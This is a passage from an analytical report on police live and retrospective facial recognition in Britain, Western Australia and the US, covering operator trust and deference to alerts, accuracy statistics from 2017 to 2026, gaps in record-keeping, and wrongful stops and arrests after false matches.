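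Before the first big Welsh deployment, an NEC engineer trained operators for about three hours, mainly on how to use the software, and police officers later briefed them on the wider operation. People who joined after that deployment learned from a colleague who had used the system before. In the vans, one operator sometimes made the decision while the others contributed little, and civilian staff often left the decision to police officers. An operator who goes along with an alert may therefore be trusting a colleague more than the software.

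### One operator's bad day

Fussey and colleagues describe one clear case of an operator losing trust in the system's alerts. During a South Wales deployment, he became visibly frustrated because his van was getting so few correct alerts. On the same day, operators elsewhere in the city centre found and arrested several wanted people.

He seems to have judged the system by what he saw in his own van. He may not have known about the arrests, or they may have mattered less to him than his own experience. His doubt could also have been justified, since a smaller share of alerts is correct where few people on the watchlist walk past. The account describes his attitude but gives no count of the alerts he accepted before and after he changed his mind, so it cannot show whether he also began to reject correct ones.

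### Six days in London

The London evidence is more detailed because Fussey and Murray published the outcome of each alert. They also published the time and similarity score of each alert from the four deployments in Soho and Romford. The table gives the totals that Fussey and colleagues later published. "Acted on" means officers judged the match credible enough to try to stop the person, and "confirmed" means an identity check proved the match correct.

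| Deployment | Watchlist | Alerts | Acted on | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 9 | 3 |

The columns add up to 43 alerts, of which officers acted on 27 and confirmed nine. In the text of the same article, however, operators found 26 of 42 alerts credible. The counts differ because one person in Romford walked past the cameras twice. Officers had stopped this person after the first alert and ignored the second, so Fussey and Murray left out the repeat, which reduced their totals to 42 alerts, 26 acted on and eight confirmed. Both counts also leave out three alerts that arrived before the street team was ready.

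In Stratford, officers acted on all five alerts, and all five were false. In Soho, they acted on the next two, one false and one correct. After these seven alerts, operators first rejected one on the third day, when the system matched a passer-by to a much older woman.

The simple model of learned trust would predict something very different. With the weights in the earlier example, five false alerts in a row would cut an operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.20, yet the London officers kept acting on alerts. Perhaps their trust was unusually resilient, or perhaps they would have stopped people whether or not they trusted the system.

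After that first rejection, operators or street officers acted on 19 of the remaining 34 alerts and rejected 15. Fussey and colleagues describe the increase in rejections as slight. If the 16 rejections had been spread at random across the 42 alerts, there would have been about a one in 40 chance of none falling in the first seven. So something had probably changed, though not necessarily trust. The watchlist had grown from 306 faces to 2,226, the operators had moved from a fixed control room in Stratford to a van in Soho, and some of the new alerts were easy to dismiss. On the second day in Soho, two of the nine alerts matched a passer-by with someone of the wrong gender.

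Fussey and Murray thought that operators were becoming more confident in their own judgement. That would fit Lee's finding that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. Operators who grew more confident would reject more alerts even if their trust in the system stayed the same. But the six deployments were spread over nearly eight months and the tables do not follow individual operators, so some of the change could reflect different people doing the job.

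### Who made the decisions in Romford

Officers acted on 43% of alerts in Soho and 67% in Romford. Much of the increase came from officers outside the van, so it may not reflect a recovery of trust among the operators inside. In Romford, the street team had phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same time as the operators. These devices also showed possible matches that scored below the van's threshold. They were meant to help officers find a person and to provide a second check, but on the last day street officers used them to make the decisive choice on at least five of the nine alerts that led to action.

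According to Fussey and Murray, the operators had rejected four of those five alerts and were still discussing the other. Judging by the researchers' log, the operators seem to have been too busy with an earlier alert to deal with one of the four. The operators themselves accepted only four of the day's 15 alerts. Over both Romford days, leaving out the repeated match, they accepted ten of 23, or 43%, the same share as in Soho.

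The street officers acted on one alert for a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. The operators rejected the match only after the stop had begun. The street officers were the second human check on the alert, and they weakened the first, the operators' review, by not waiting for it.

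The same devices showed whether the alerts that operators had rejected were correct, which operators rarely learn. They had been right to reject three of the four, but the fourth led to the arrest of a wanted person. In Soho, too, one officer hurried out of the van to stop someone while his colleagues were concluding that the age difference was too great for a match, and the match turned out to be correct. Without these two stops, the operators would have had no reason to doubt their judgement.

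Arrests could also mislead operators about whether an alert was correct. The first person officers stopped in Soho was not the person on the watchlist but was wanted for something else, so they made an arrest. In Romford, the system correctly identified someone whose case the courts had already dealt with, and officers took no action.

### How sure officers needed to be

London operators were supposed to accept a match on the balance of probability, that is, if it was more likely right than wrong. Officers tried to stop 26 people, but four disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 showed that eight of the matches (36%) were correct. Even if all four missing people had been correctly matched, only 12 of 26 matches (46%) would have been right. Officers must often have overestimated how likely a match was to be correct, or acted on weaker evidence than the standard required.

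Under the earlier section's rule for acting, an alert with a 36% chance of being correct justifies a stop only if a wrong stop does less than about 57% as much harm as a correct stop does good. Some officers may have judged the harm to be that low, since most of these encounters began with a request for identification. The case of the boy in Romford shows that a wrong stop can do much more harm.

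The results caused a public dispute. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the Metropolitan Police had attacked the findings, and described the system as 81% inaccurate. That percentage counts all 34 unconfirmed alerts as errors, including the 16 that officers rejected and the four for people they lost, some of whom the system may have matched correctly. Of the alerts that officers checked, 64% were false.

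### The flood of alerts in Cardiff

Operators in South Wales, unlike those in London, began by rejecting most alerts. The force's first major operation with the system was the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, which it policed over four days. The system issued 2,632 alerts, more than 650 a day across all sites, and operators accepted 78, or 3%. The threshold was 0.55, the same as in London. If the operators had accepted alerts at the London rate, they would have sent officers after more than 1,600 people.

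In the Cardiff logs, operators recorded no clear decision for roughly a quarter of the alerts. Excluding those raises the share they accepted to about 4%. South Wales Police later published different totals, with 173 correct alerts out of 2,470, or 7%. By any of these counts, operators rejected most alerts.

The operators may have been ignoring alerts because so many were false, though this does not prove it. The alerts were often poor. Some watchlist photographs came from surveillance or social media and showed people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Photographs of 15 people caused more than a quarter of all alerts, an average of over 40 per person, and 13 of the 15 had pictures that did not come from police custody. An operator who had dismissed many matches to the same photograph had good reason to distrust the next one, but might then let the right person walk past.

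Davies and colleagues found that the many false alerts left operators bored, frustrated and lacking confidence in the system. The software also froze when crowds were dense, and one researcher recorded a delay of 90 seconds between the camera image and the alert. By then the person could be far away, and one operator called the tool "operationally useless". The delay would have given operators a reason to reject an alert even if they believed it.

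South Wales Police then used better photographs, tried different thresholds and, in late 2017, moved to a new NEC algorithm. The table shows how often operators judged alerts correct at five events.

| Event | Threshold | Alerts | Accepted by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, 2017 | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, September 2017 | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Boxing match, October 2017 | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
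| Autumn rugby matches, 2017 | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Six Nations rugby matches, 2018 | mostly 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |

Davies and colleagues attribute the rise from 3% to 46% to the new algorithm and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings. The events in between suggest that the threshold mattered too. Operators accepted 61% of the old algorithm's alerts at the Elvis festival, where the threshold was 0.60, but only 14% of the new algorithm's alerts at the autumn rugby matches, where it was 0.57. The events also differed in crowds, light and watchlists, and some had very few alerts, so the figures are not enough to separate these causes.

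Davies and colleagues observed that better results had improved operators' confidence by the time of the boxing match, yet operators accepted only five of 60 alerts there. Confidence in a system can evidently grow while people reject nearly everything it produces. The operators may have been comparing it with the chaos of the football final, or been impressed by the new algorithm, which the force was trying out on one laptop that day. A manager who measured trust by the acceptance rate would have concluded that operators had lost faith in the system since the Elvis festival.

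The South Wales evaluation calls an alert a "true positive" if the operator judged it correct, whether or not anyone checked. At the Six Nations matches, new logbooks also recorded what happened next. Of the 22 alerts that operators accepted, five led to an arrest after officers confirmed the match, and seven led officers to stop the wrong person. The logs give no clear outcome for the other ten. Of the 12 alerts with a known outcome, five (42%) were correct. This is close to the London figure of 36%, even though the Welsh operators accepted a smaller share of alerts (46% compared with 62%).

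Operators did not always find out whether an alert they had accepted was correct. The street team was sometimes missing or busy elsewhere, and operators told the researchers that they wanted to hear more about what happened after a stop. Their experience was therefore even more selective than assumed in the theory section.

### Scores read aloud

South Wales trainers told operators to ignore similarity scores and look at the faces, but Fussey and colleagues saw scores regularly influence decisions. Operators read them aloud, especially high ones, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop.

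Davies and colleagues found that operators at the rugby matches were more likely to accept alerts with higher scores. Faces with a high score usually look more alike, so operators may have been responding to the resemblance rather than the score. At the football final, operators accepted too few alerts to show a clear relationship between score and acceptance.

Fussey and Murray's London log gives the scores for the 37 counted alerts in Soho and Romford, so readers can check whether the scores deserved attention.

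| Similarity score | Alerts | Acted on | Identity checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.61 or higher | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On these days in London, every match that officers checked with a score of 0.61 or above was correct, but only two of the 11 below that were, so giving weight to a high score would have been justified. But in the laboratory, Kokje and colleagues found that scores did not help people when the system was wrong. The London figures come from few alerts, and the 0.61 cutoff was chosen after the results were known, so a force could not safely adopt it as a rule.

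Operators accepted six of eight alerts on the first day in Romford. Another possible explanation for why they accepted more that day is that the alerts were better. The table shows that three of the eight scored 0.61 or more, and all three were correct.

Officers acted on half of the low-scoring alerts, and most of those they checked were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.61 would have spared nine people a mistaken stop on these four days. But the system would also have missed at least two people it had correctly identified, and possibly more among the alerts that nobody checked.

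### Pressure to act

Officers heard mixed messages before they started work. Every London briefing that the researchers attended stressed that an alert alone did not prove a match. But the "100% effective" claim mentioned earlier came from a briefing on the day of the first Stratford deployment, when all four alerts that officers acted on were false. In July, another officer described the technology as very accurate. Fussey and Murray noticed this overconfidence less often in later deployments, and found that the people who operated the system held more nuanced views.

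The change fits the idea that experience gradually corrects people's initial beliefs. But the organisers may also have become more careful about what they said in front of researchers, or different officers may have given the later briefings.

The rule for settling disagreements also favoured action. If two London operators disagreed about an alert, they always decided to intervene. South Wales operators did not follow this rule. We can calculate its effect by assuming, for simplicity, that each operator independently accepts 90% of correct alerts and 15% of false ones, as in the earlier example.

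| Rule for two operators | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either accepts | 99% | 28% |
| Act only if both accept | 81% | 2% |

Under the London rule, adding a second operator nearly doubles the share of false alerts that lead to a stop. Requiring both operators to agree nearly eliminates such stops but misses almost a fifth of the wanted people. Real operators sit side by side and look at the same images, so their errors would overlap and the difference between the rules would be smaller.

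Operators also had very little time. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a person would pass the officers within seconds of an alert. Standing farther away would have given operators longer to think but made it easier to lose the person in the crowd. Some operators therefore radioed a description while they were still deciding. Every time this happened, officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators later rejected the match. Fussey and Murray call this a presumption to intervene.

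Broken equipment made matters worse. On the first day in Soho, an operator accepted a match almost instantly and tried to radio the street team. The radio failed, as did the tablets that should have shown officers the images. He leaned out of the van to try again, then ran after the man, who had by then crossed almost all of Leicester Square. The match, which had scored only 0.57, was false. When the team reviewed the images later, they saw that the person on the watchlist had moles on his face and eyes of a different colour.

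The operator acted despite visible evidence against the match, but he had hardly any time to look for that evidence, and nobody knows what he would have decided without the alert. The episode therefore can't be firmly attributed to automation bias, but it does show that a human check can fail even when the differences between two faces are plain on a second look.

Boredom may have the same effect. On the second day in Stratford, operators received only one alert in a ten-hour deployment. They acted on it, and it was false. Fussey and colleagues suggest that operators may give more weight to the system after a long quiet period because an alert offers relief and something to do. One alert is not enough to test this idea, and officers had also acted on every alert on the busier day before. Fussey and Murray proposed measuring whether operators accept more alerts, and make more mistakes, after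 long quiet periods. The question matters more for precise systems because their operators wait longer between alerts.

Officers sometimes could not act on matches they believed. At the boxing match in Cardiff, two alerts arrived almost together and there were not enough street officers to deal with both. In Soho, a camera captured a man's face but not his clothes, so operators could describe him only as a blond man in his twenties to colleagues searching a crowd before Christmas.

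### Analysts who changed how they searched

The South Wales trial also included retrospective searches, which a separate team ran against about 450,000 custody photographs. Researchers spent only eight hours with this team, but saw its working habits change after the new algorithm arrived.

Analysts had little confidence in the old algorithm's results. The right face could be far down the list, in one case 197th out of 200. Analysts began with a low threshold, looked for a possible match, then raised the threshold and searched again to see whether the same face returned. Several repeated this process a number of times and became more confident whenever the face reappeared.

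This was less reassuring than it seemed. A face that scores 0.68 will appear at any threshold below 0.68, because the algorithm makes the same comparison each time. The analysts distrusted the system and wanted an independent check on it, but they were only finding out the approximate score, which gave them no new evidence for the match.

After the change, analysts started at a threshold of around 0.70 and expected to find a strong match immediately. If none appeared, they lowered the threshold. Davies and colleagues link this habit to greater confidence in the system. Among images good enough to search, the share for which analysts reported a possible match rose from about half to more than 70%. Better algorithms and better images could explain the increase, but analysts who expect a match may also be more likely to see one. The evaluation did not check their matches against the suspects'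 true identities, so it cannot show how much each factor contributed.

In a later set of results, 90% of the faces that analysts selected came from the first ten places on the list. Davies and colleagues suggested that analysts short of time could look only at those ten. But the figure comes from the analysts' own choices. If they paid less attention to lower places, as fingerprint examiners did in the experiment with shuffled lists, they would have found fewer matches there, and stopping at ten would seem safer than it is.

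When analysts were unsure about a face, they sometimes looked up the candidate's location and previous offences. A suspect's location may be useful evidence for an investigator, but it does not help establish whether two faces match. Information about previous offences may have swayed the analysts, as it did the participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, and made the analysts feel that a second source had confirmed the match.

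### What officers said

After the Champions League final, 31 operators answered a questionnaire, 82% of those invited. Their answers were much more positive than their behaviour in the vans suggested. On a scale from 1 to 5, 81% rated their experience with the system at 4 or 5, and 84% said they would volunteer again. All the respondents said they felt confident about using it in future.

These answers are consistent with the frustration that researchers saw. The question about confidence was about operating the system, and someone can be sure how to work the controls and still expect most alerts to be false. The operators had also just taken part in a prominent project run by their own force, which may have made them reluctant to criticise it. The survey took place before the new algorithm and was not repeated, so it offers little evidence of how trust developed afterwards.

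Officers who did not operate these systems were often more doubtful. Urquhart and Miranda (2021), in *Policing faces*, interviewed 26 frontline officers from two British forces in 2018 and 2019, for about 45 minutes each, and found most of them sceptical. One sergeant had seen face recognition work a couple of times and said it produced "all sorts of random decisions". Another officer did not know whether real systems could do what films portray. A third trusted DNA and fingerprints because they were unique to a person, but was unsure about relying on a computer to recognise a face.

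For many of these officers, scepticism came from the technology's reputation, films and general attitudes to computers rather than from using it. In the terms of the theory section, it was mostly a prior belief rather than learned trust. Some objections were unrelated to accuracy, so an officer could hold them and still believe an alert. Officers mentioned cost, privacy and public confidence, and several saw little need for the technology where they already knew most of the local offenders.

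The interviews matter because frontline officers like these would have to act on an operator's decision. A sceptical officer might question a match that the operators in the van had accepted, and so provide a real second check. But the interviews did not test how these officers would respond to a radio message, and in Romford officers on the street pressed ahead with matches that the operators had rejected. Several interviewees also pointed out that they already had mobile fingerprint scanners to identify people. An officer who doubts a match can therefore stop the person anyway and check their fingerprints.

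## Operational records: what today's operators see

In the trials of 2017 to 2019, most alerts that officers checked were false. According to police figures for 2025 and 2026, nearly every alert is now correct, so today's operators learn about the system mainly from its successes.

### Ten alerts a day in London

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of the force's annual report, reports 962 arrests for the year to September 2025. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds that the force deployed the system 203 times that year. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false.

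The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results of each deployment. From January to August 2026, the force deployed live facial recognition 240 times and scanned about 4.0 million faces. It recorded 2,372 alerts, of which 13 were false, and made 1,230 arrests.

The average deployment lasted about five hours and produced ten alerts, or one every half hour. But two August deployments produced none, while four sites in west London produced 221 in two days at the end of that month. Only one of those 221 alerts was false.

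About 52% of the alerts led to an arrest. Officers took no action on another 36%, even though the force counted nearly all of these alerts as correct. Many people on the watchlist are not wanted for arrest, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) noted of the previous year's figures, so arrests are a poor guide to accuracy. Some arrests also come from ordinary police work nearby. In Suffolk, police recorded two arrests during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

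### Errors per face and errors per alert

Western Australia Police ran a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) gives the final figures as 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 122 arrests over 100 deployments. Nine alerts were wrong. The police reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by all scanned faces. Of the alerts themselves, 3.1% were wrong, a precision of 96.9%.

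London's police commissioner made a similar choice in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, comparing 12 false alerts in a year with more than three million faces. The table adds figures from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) and from Sussex, where all 61 alerts in three months were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

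| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Precision | False alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 99.5% | 0.0003% |
| London, January to August 2026 | about 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | 99.5% | 0.0003% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 96.9% | 0.00065% |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to July 2026 | about 678,000 | 263 | 2 | 99.2% | 0.0003% |
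| Sussex, three months | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In 2026, a face scanned in Western Australia was about twice as likely to trigger a false alert as one scanned in London. The share of alerts that were false was nearly six times as high in Western Australia, because the cameras there correctly identified far fewer people on the watchlist. The Australian list held around 4,000 people when the trial began, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, while London's held about 18,000.

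The false alert rate per face and the rate per alert can differ especially widely on a single day. In Cricklewood, north London, on 3 August 2026, one of six alerts was false, so the operator saw a false alert rate of 17%. The register lists the rate as 0.028% because it divides by the 3,500 faces the cameras scanned.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a different measure, the share of arrested people the courts do not convict. That would reflect the strength of the case against each person more than the accuracy of the match, since a court can acquit someone the system identified correctly.

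The error rate in the Australian trial fell over time. Two of the 33 alerts in the first week were wrong. By September, eight of 209 had been wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Only one of the last 83 was an error. Operators may have found the system more trustworthy by the end, but with so few errors, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

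### Weeks without a false alert

The London and Manchester registers do not identify operators, so how often one operator sees a false alert can only be inferred. London's 13 false alerts in 2026 came from 12 of its 240 deployments, or one in 20. An operator who worked two deployments a week would therefore go about ten weeks, on average, between days with a false alert, and one who worked a single deployment a week would go nearly five months. If false alerts occurred at random, about one in ten operators working weekly would finish a year of 46 deployments without seeing any. The true gaps may be longer because colleagues in the same van share the alerts.

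Some runs of correct alerts were very long. Between 16 April and 19 June, London recorded 706 alerts at 74 deployments, none of them false. Greater Manchester recorded 161 alerts with no errors between 10 November and 16 April. Operators in Sussex had no recorded false alert to learn from, but their 61 correct alerts in a row are still compatible with a system whose alerts are wrong up to about 5% of the time.

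Fysh and Bindemann's students followed wrong labels most readily after 140 pairs without an error. Manchester's operators saw a longer run without an error, though it was split among them and spread over five months. If they respond as people do in the laboratory, the low-prevalence effect would also make them more inclined to see a match. The published figures don't show whether this has happened.

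At today's precision, the operator from the earlier examples, who accepts 90% of correct alerts and 15% of false ones, has even less reason to act on her doubts. At London's precision in 2026, an alert that looks wrong to her still has about a 96% chance of being correct. Rejecting it makes sense only if a wrong stop does more than 21 times as much harm as a correct stop does good. At the Western Australian precision, the chance is about 79%, and the threshold falls to about four times as much harm.

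If a police force wants operators to reject doubtful alerts from a highly precise system, it has to tell them how seriously to take a wrong stop.

### What happened to the known false alerts

The BBC's figures for the year to September 2025 come closest to a rejection rate. Police stopped six of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged. Western Australia's police commissioner said that all nine wrong alerts there led to a conversation with the person flagged, although officers had to verify every alert before acting. In total, 15 of the 19 known false alerts in the two places led to an encounter.

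Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted only 21% of the false matches in their hardest group. The contrast could mean that operators defer heavily to these systems, but there are other explanations. Live systems probably give operators closer lookalikes than the experiment did, and street cameras take worse pictures. The four Londoners who were not stopped may also have been lost in the crowd, rather than let go because an operator doubted the match.

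The way police discover errors also distorts the figure. Nobody usually follows up the alerts that operators dismiss, so a false one among them may never be counted. The known false alerts would then be mostly ones that operators accepted, and even a careful team would seem to have accepted nearly every false alert it received.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups, but if the human check had been weak that year, most of the people harmed would have been black.

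### What the records leave out

London's register counts confirmed and unconfirmed alerts separately. It lists about 2,320 true alerts as confirmed and 37 as unconfirmed. Both London's and Greater Manchester's registers record zero unconfirmed false alerts for every deployment from January to August.

In the College of Policing's definitions, "confirmed" means that an officer has met the person. If the London register follows those definitions, officers met the person in about 98% of cases, and operators dismissed no alerts on their own judgement in eight months. In the London trials, officers had tried to stop people after only 62% of alerts.

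That would be a striking change, but the force may use the words differently. In the previous year, it counted alerts for four people as false without stopping them, so it may confirm some errors by rechecking the images. It may also record a dismissed alert under another heading. The published columns do not separate an operator's decision from what officers later found.

Even the count of errors can be uncertain. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that Greater Manchester Police told the public the system had misidentified only one person, a woman at the Manchester Marathon. The force's own register lists two false alerts, one in the city centre in November 2025 and one at the marathon in April 2026.

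Four missing pieces of information would say more about operators than further totals of faces and arrests.

| Missing information | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The operator's decision on each alert, before any encounter | How many alerts operators reject |
| A later check of the rejected alerts | Whether they were right to reject them |
| The time between the alert and the decision | Whether operators look more briefly after a long run of correct alerts |
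| An anonymous code for each operator | Whether one person defers while another doubts everything |

Some forces may already hold part of this. British Transport Police, for instance, require operators to log each decision.

The most useful comparison would be between how often an operator rejects false alerts and how often the same operator rejects correct ones. Here are three imaginary operators.

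| Operator | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the faces well | 80% | 10% |
| Defers to the system | 5% | 1% |
| Distrusts the system | 65% | 60% |

The overall rejection rate would be misleading. Of 1,000 alerts at London's precision, five or six are false. The first operator would catch four or five of these but also reject about 100 correct alerts. The second would probably catch none and reject only ten correct alerts. A supervisor who counted missed arrests would prefer the second operator, and would see so few false alerts that it would be hard to notice the operator was missing them.

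To separate deference from honest mistakes, a force could also show the same pairs of faces to comparable operators without telling them the system had found a match.

Ordinary deployments produce too few false alerts to compare teams in this way. Distinguishing a team that rejects half of its false alerts from one that rejects 80% would take roughly 40 false alerts per team. At the 2026 rate, all of London would take about two years to produce 40. Inserting known false alerts as tests would provide enough data much sooner.

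### Retrospective searches

Desk searches far outnumber live alerts, but police know less about their results. UK law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 search requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of an official inspection published in November 2026. Many forces lacked the information to judge how well they used the searches or how much the searches contributed to investigations.

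*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary by the inspectorate HMICFRS, reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the full report as finding a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

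Experienced investigators generally understood the limits better. This is some evidence that experience doesn't inevitably make people defer, but the investigators may have learned caution from detective work in general rather than from using face recognition. Knowing the rule also doesn't mean that someone examines faces closely. Inspectors can see from a case file whether an officer made further enquiries, but would find it much harder to tell whether the analyst had compared the faces independently.

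A Home Office survey published alongside the inspection points to the same gap in knowledge. It drew 779 responses from users of the Police National Database, about 13% of those eligible. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the results for all users could be worse.

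Audits could correct bad habits, but few forces carry them out as national rules require. According to figures LBC cites, two forces in England and Wales had audited the required 1% of their records, and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete information or none.

The inspection also describes how pressure for results can affect what analysts see. In 2024, after the National Physical Laboratory found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups, police raised the threshold. Both false and successful matches fell. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from police. An analyst who noticed more or fewer plausible faces during those weeks could have wrongly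 concluded that the algorithm had changed.

Counts of successful identifications do not measure how accurate analysts are. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police identified people in 10,431 images in the year to March 2025, and that software accounted for 2,126 of them. The figures do not show how many wrong candidates analysts rejected or accepted. Computer Weekly reports that a review of Police Scotland found no information on false positives, false negatives or how many identifications led to an arrest or a resolved case. Scottish police had run 3,813 searches of the national database in a year, but their analysts had little evidence of whether they were improving with practice.

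## Case reports: wrongful stops and arrests after a false match

Court papers and news reports include some details missing from the registers, such as what a particular officer saw and did after a false match. Most of these details come from people who sued or complained and from their lawyers, and police still dispute some of them.

### A live stop in London

On 23 February 2024, a live system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with a photograph of his brother on the Metropolitan Police watchlist. The brother was wanted by a court for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes what happened after the match. In that judgment, the High Court rejected Thompson's later challenge to the force's policy.

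Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after seeing a picture of his passport on his phone and checking police records on his brother. The stop lasted 20 minutes, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Officers who doubt a match are not trusting the software blindly, but Thompson still had to prove that he was someone else. He found the experience distressing, though the officers may have thought a few more questions would do little harm. But the error became clear during the encounter, so the officers could have told the operator about it the same day.

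### An arrest in Southampton

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at home in Southampton in January 2026 when police arrested him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) reports that Thames Valley Police had run security camera footage through face recognition software, which matched the suspect with a police photograph of Choudhury. The police had that photograph only because he had been wrongly arrested in 2021.

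The force said that the investigating officers had themselves compared the images and judged that Choudhury was the suspect. Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* adds that officers from Hampshire, the local force, arrested him, and that he then had to wait for Thames Valley officers to come and question him.

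Choudhury said those officers told him they had known he wasn't the suspect once they looked at the footage and his picture. If so, two sets of officers from the same force reached opposite conclusions about the same faces. The first set may have deferred to the software or been worse at comparing faces. The second set may also have been helped by knowing that he denied the burglary and had an alibi.

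Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. An officer told Choudhury that bias in the technology might have caused the arrest, but saw no need to raise the case so that others could learn from it, because a strategic review was already under way. The analyst who passed on the match may therefore never have heard about the error.

### Matches passed from one agency to another

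Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when someone there impersonated bank customers and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) trace how she became the suspect. The ACLU has taken up her case and campaigns against police use of face recognition.

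A bank investigator emailed an image of the suspect to a list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The bank investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but didn't say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as a woman already under investigation in the first county.

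Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also did not investigate a name on one of the fraudulent cheques. In June 2021, guards at a military base checked her identity, found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

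Detectives in the second and third counties may not have known that software was involved. They might have trusted the bank or their colleagues in the first county, so automation bias may not explain their decisions. The person who ran the search has not been identified, so nobody can tell them about the mistake.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) explains that police in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph on a fake ID that a suspect had used. They shared the result with Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with images from the banks' security cameras.

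The software may even have matched the face on the card correctly. If the fraudster had put a picture of Lipps on it, a correct match would identify Lipps without showing who had used the card. West Fargo police had the same match and decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Fargo's police chief said his detectives had also taken steps independent of AI, but it was unclear what other evidence linked Lipps to the fraud. A judge signed the warrant on 1 July 2025, and US marshals arrested her on 14 July. She first appeared in court in North Dakota on 31 October, but the detective didn't learn she was in the state until 5 December, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Her lawyer found bank records that placed her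 in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and the authorities dropped the charges on 23 December.

The police still did not know what had gone wrong. The chief learned only in March 2026 that the searched photograph had come from the fake ID. That same week, his department said it had used the right safeguards. The department has also said that prosecutors could refile the charges.

A Florida case shows how a weak match can come to sound certain. An officer in Jacksonville Beach used his phone to photograph a restaurant's security screen showing a man suspected of trying to lure away a child. The resulting list of possible matches included Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, according to his legal complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. But a police report described the result as a match with 93% confidence,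 according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

The restaurant manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and the investigator's search of licence-plate records found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the town around the time of the crime. In his lawsuit, Dillon accuses the investigator of leaving important evidence in his favour out of the warrant application. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work on the day of the crime.

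The table compares how long it took to end each case.

| Person | Use of face recognition | Evidence against the accusation | Time from stop or arrest to release or dropped charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaun Thompson | Live | Passport photo and records on his brother | About 20 minutes |
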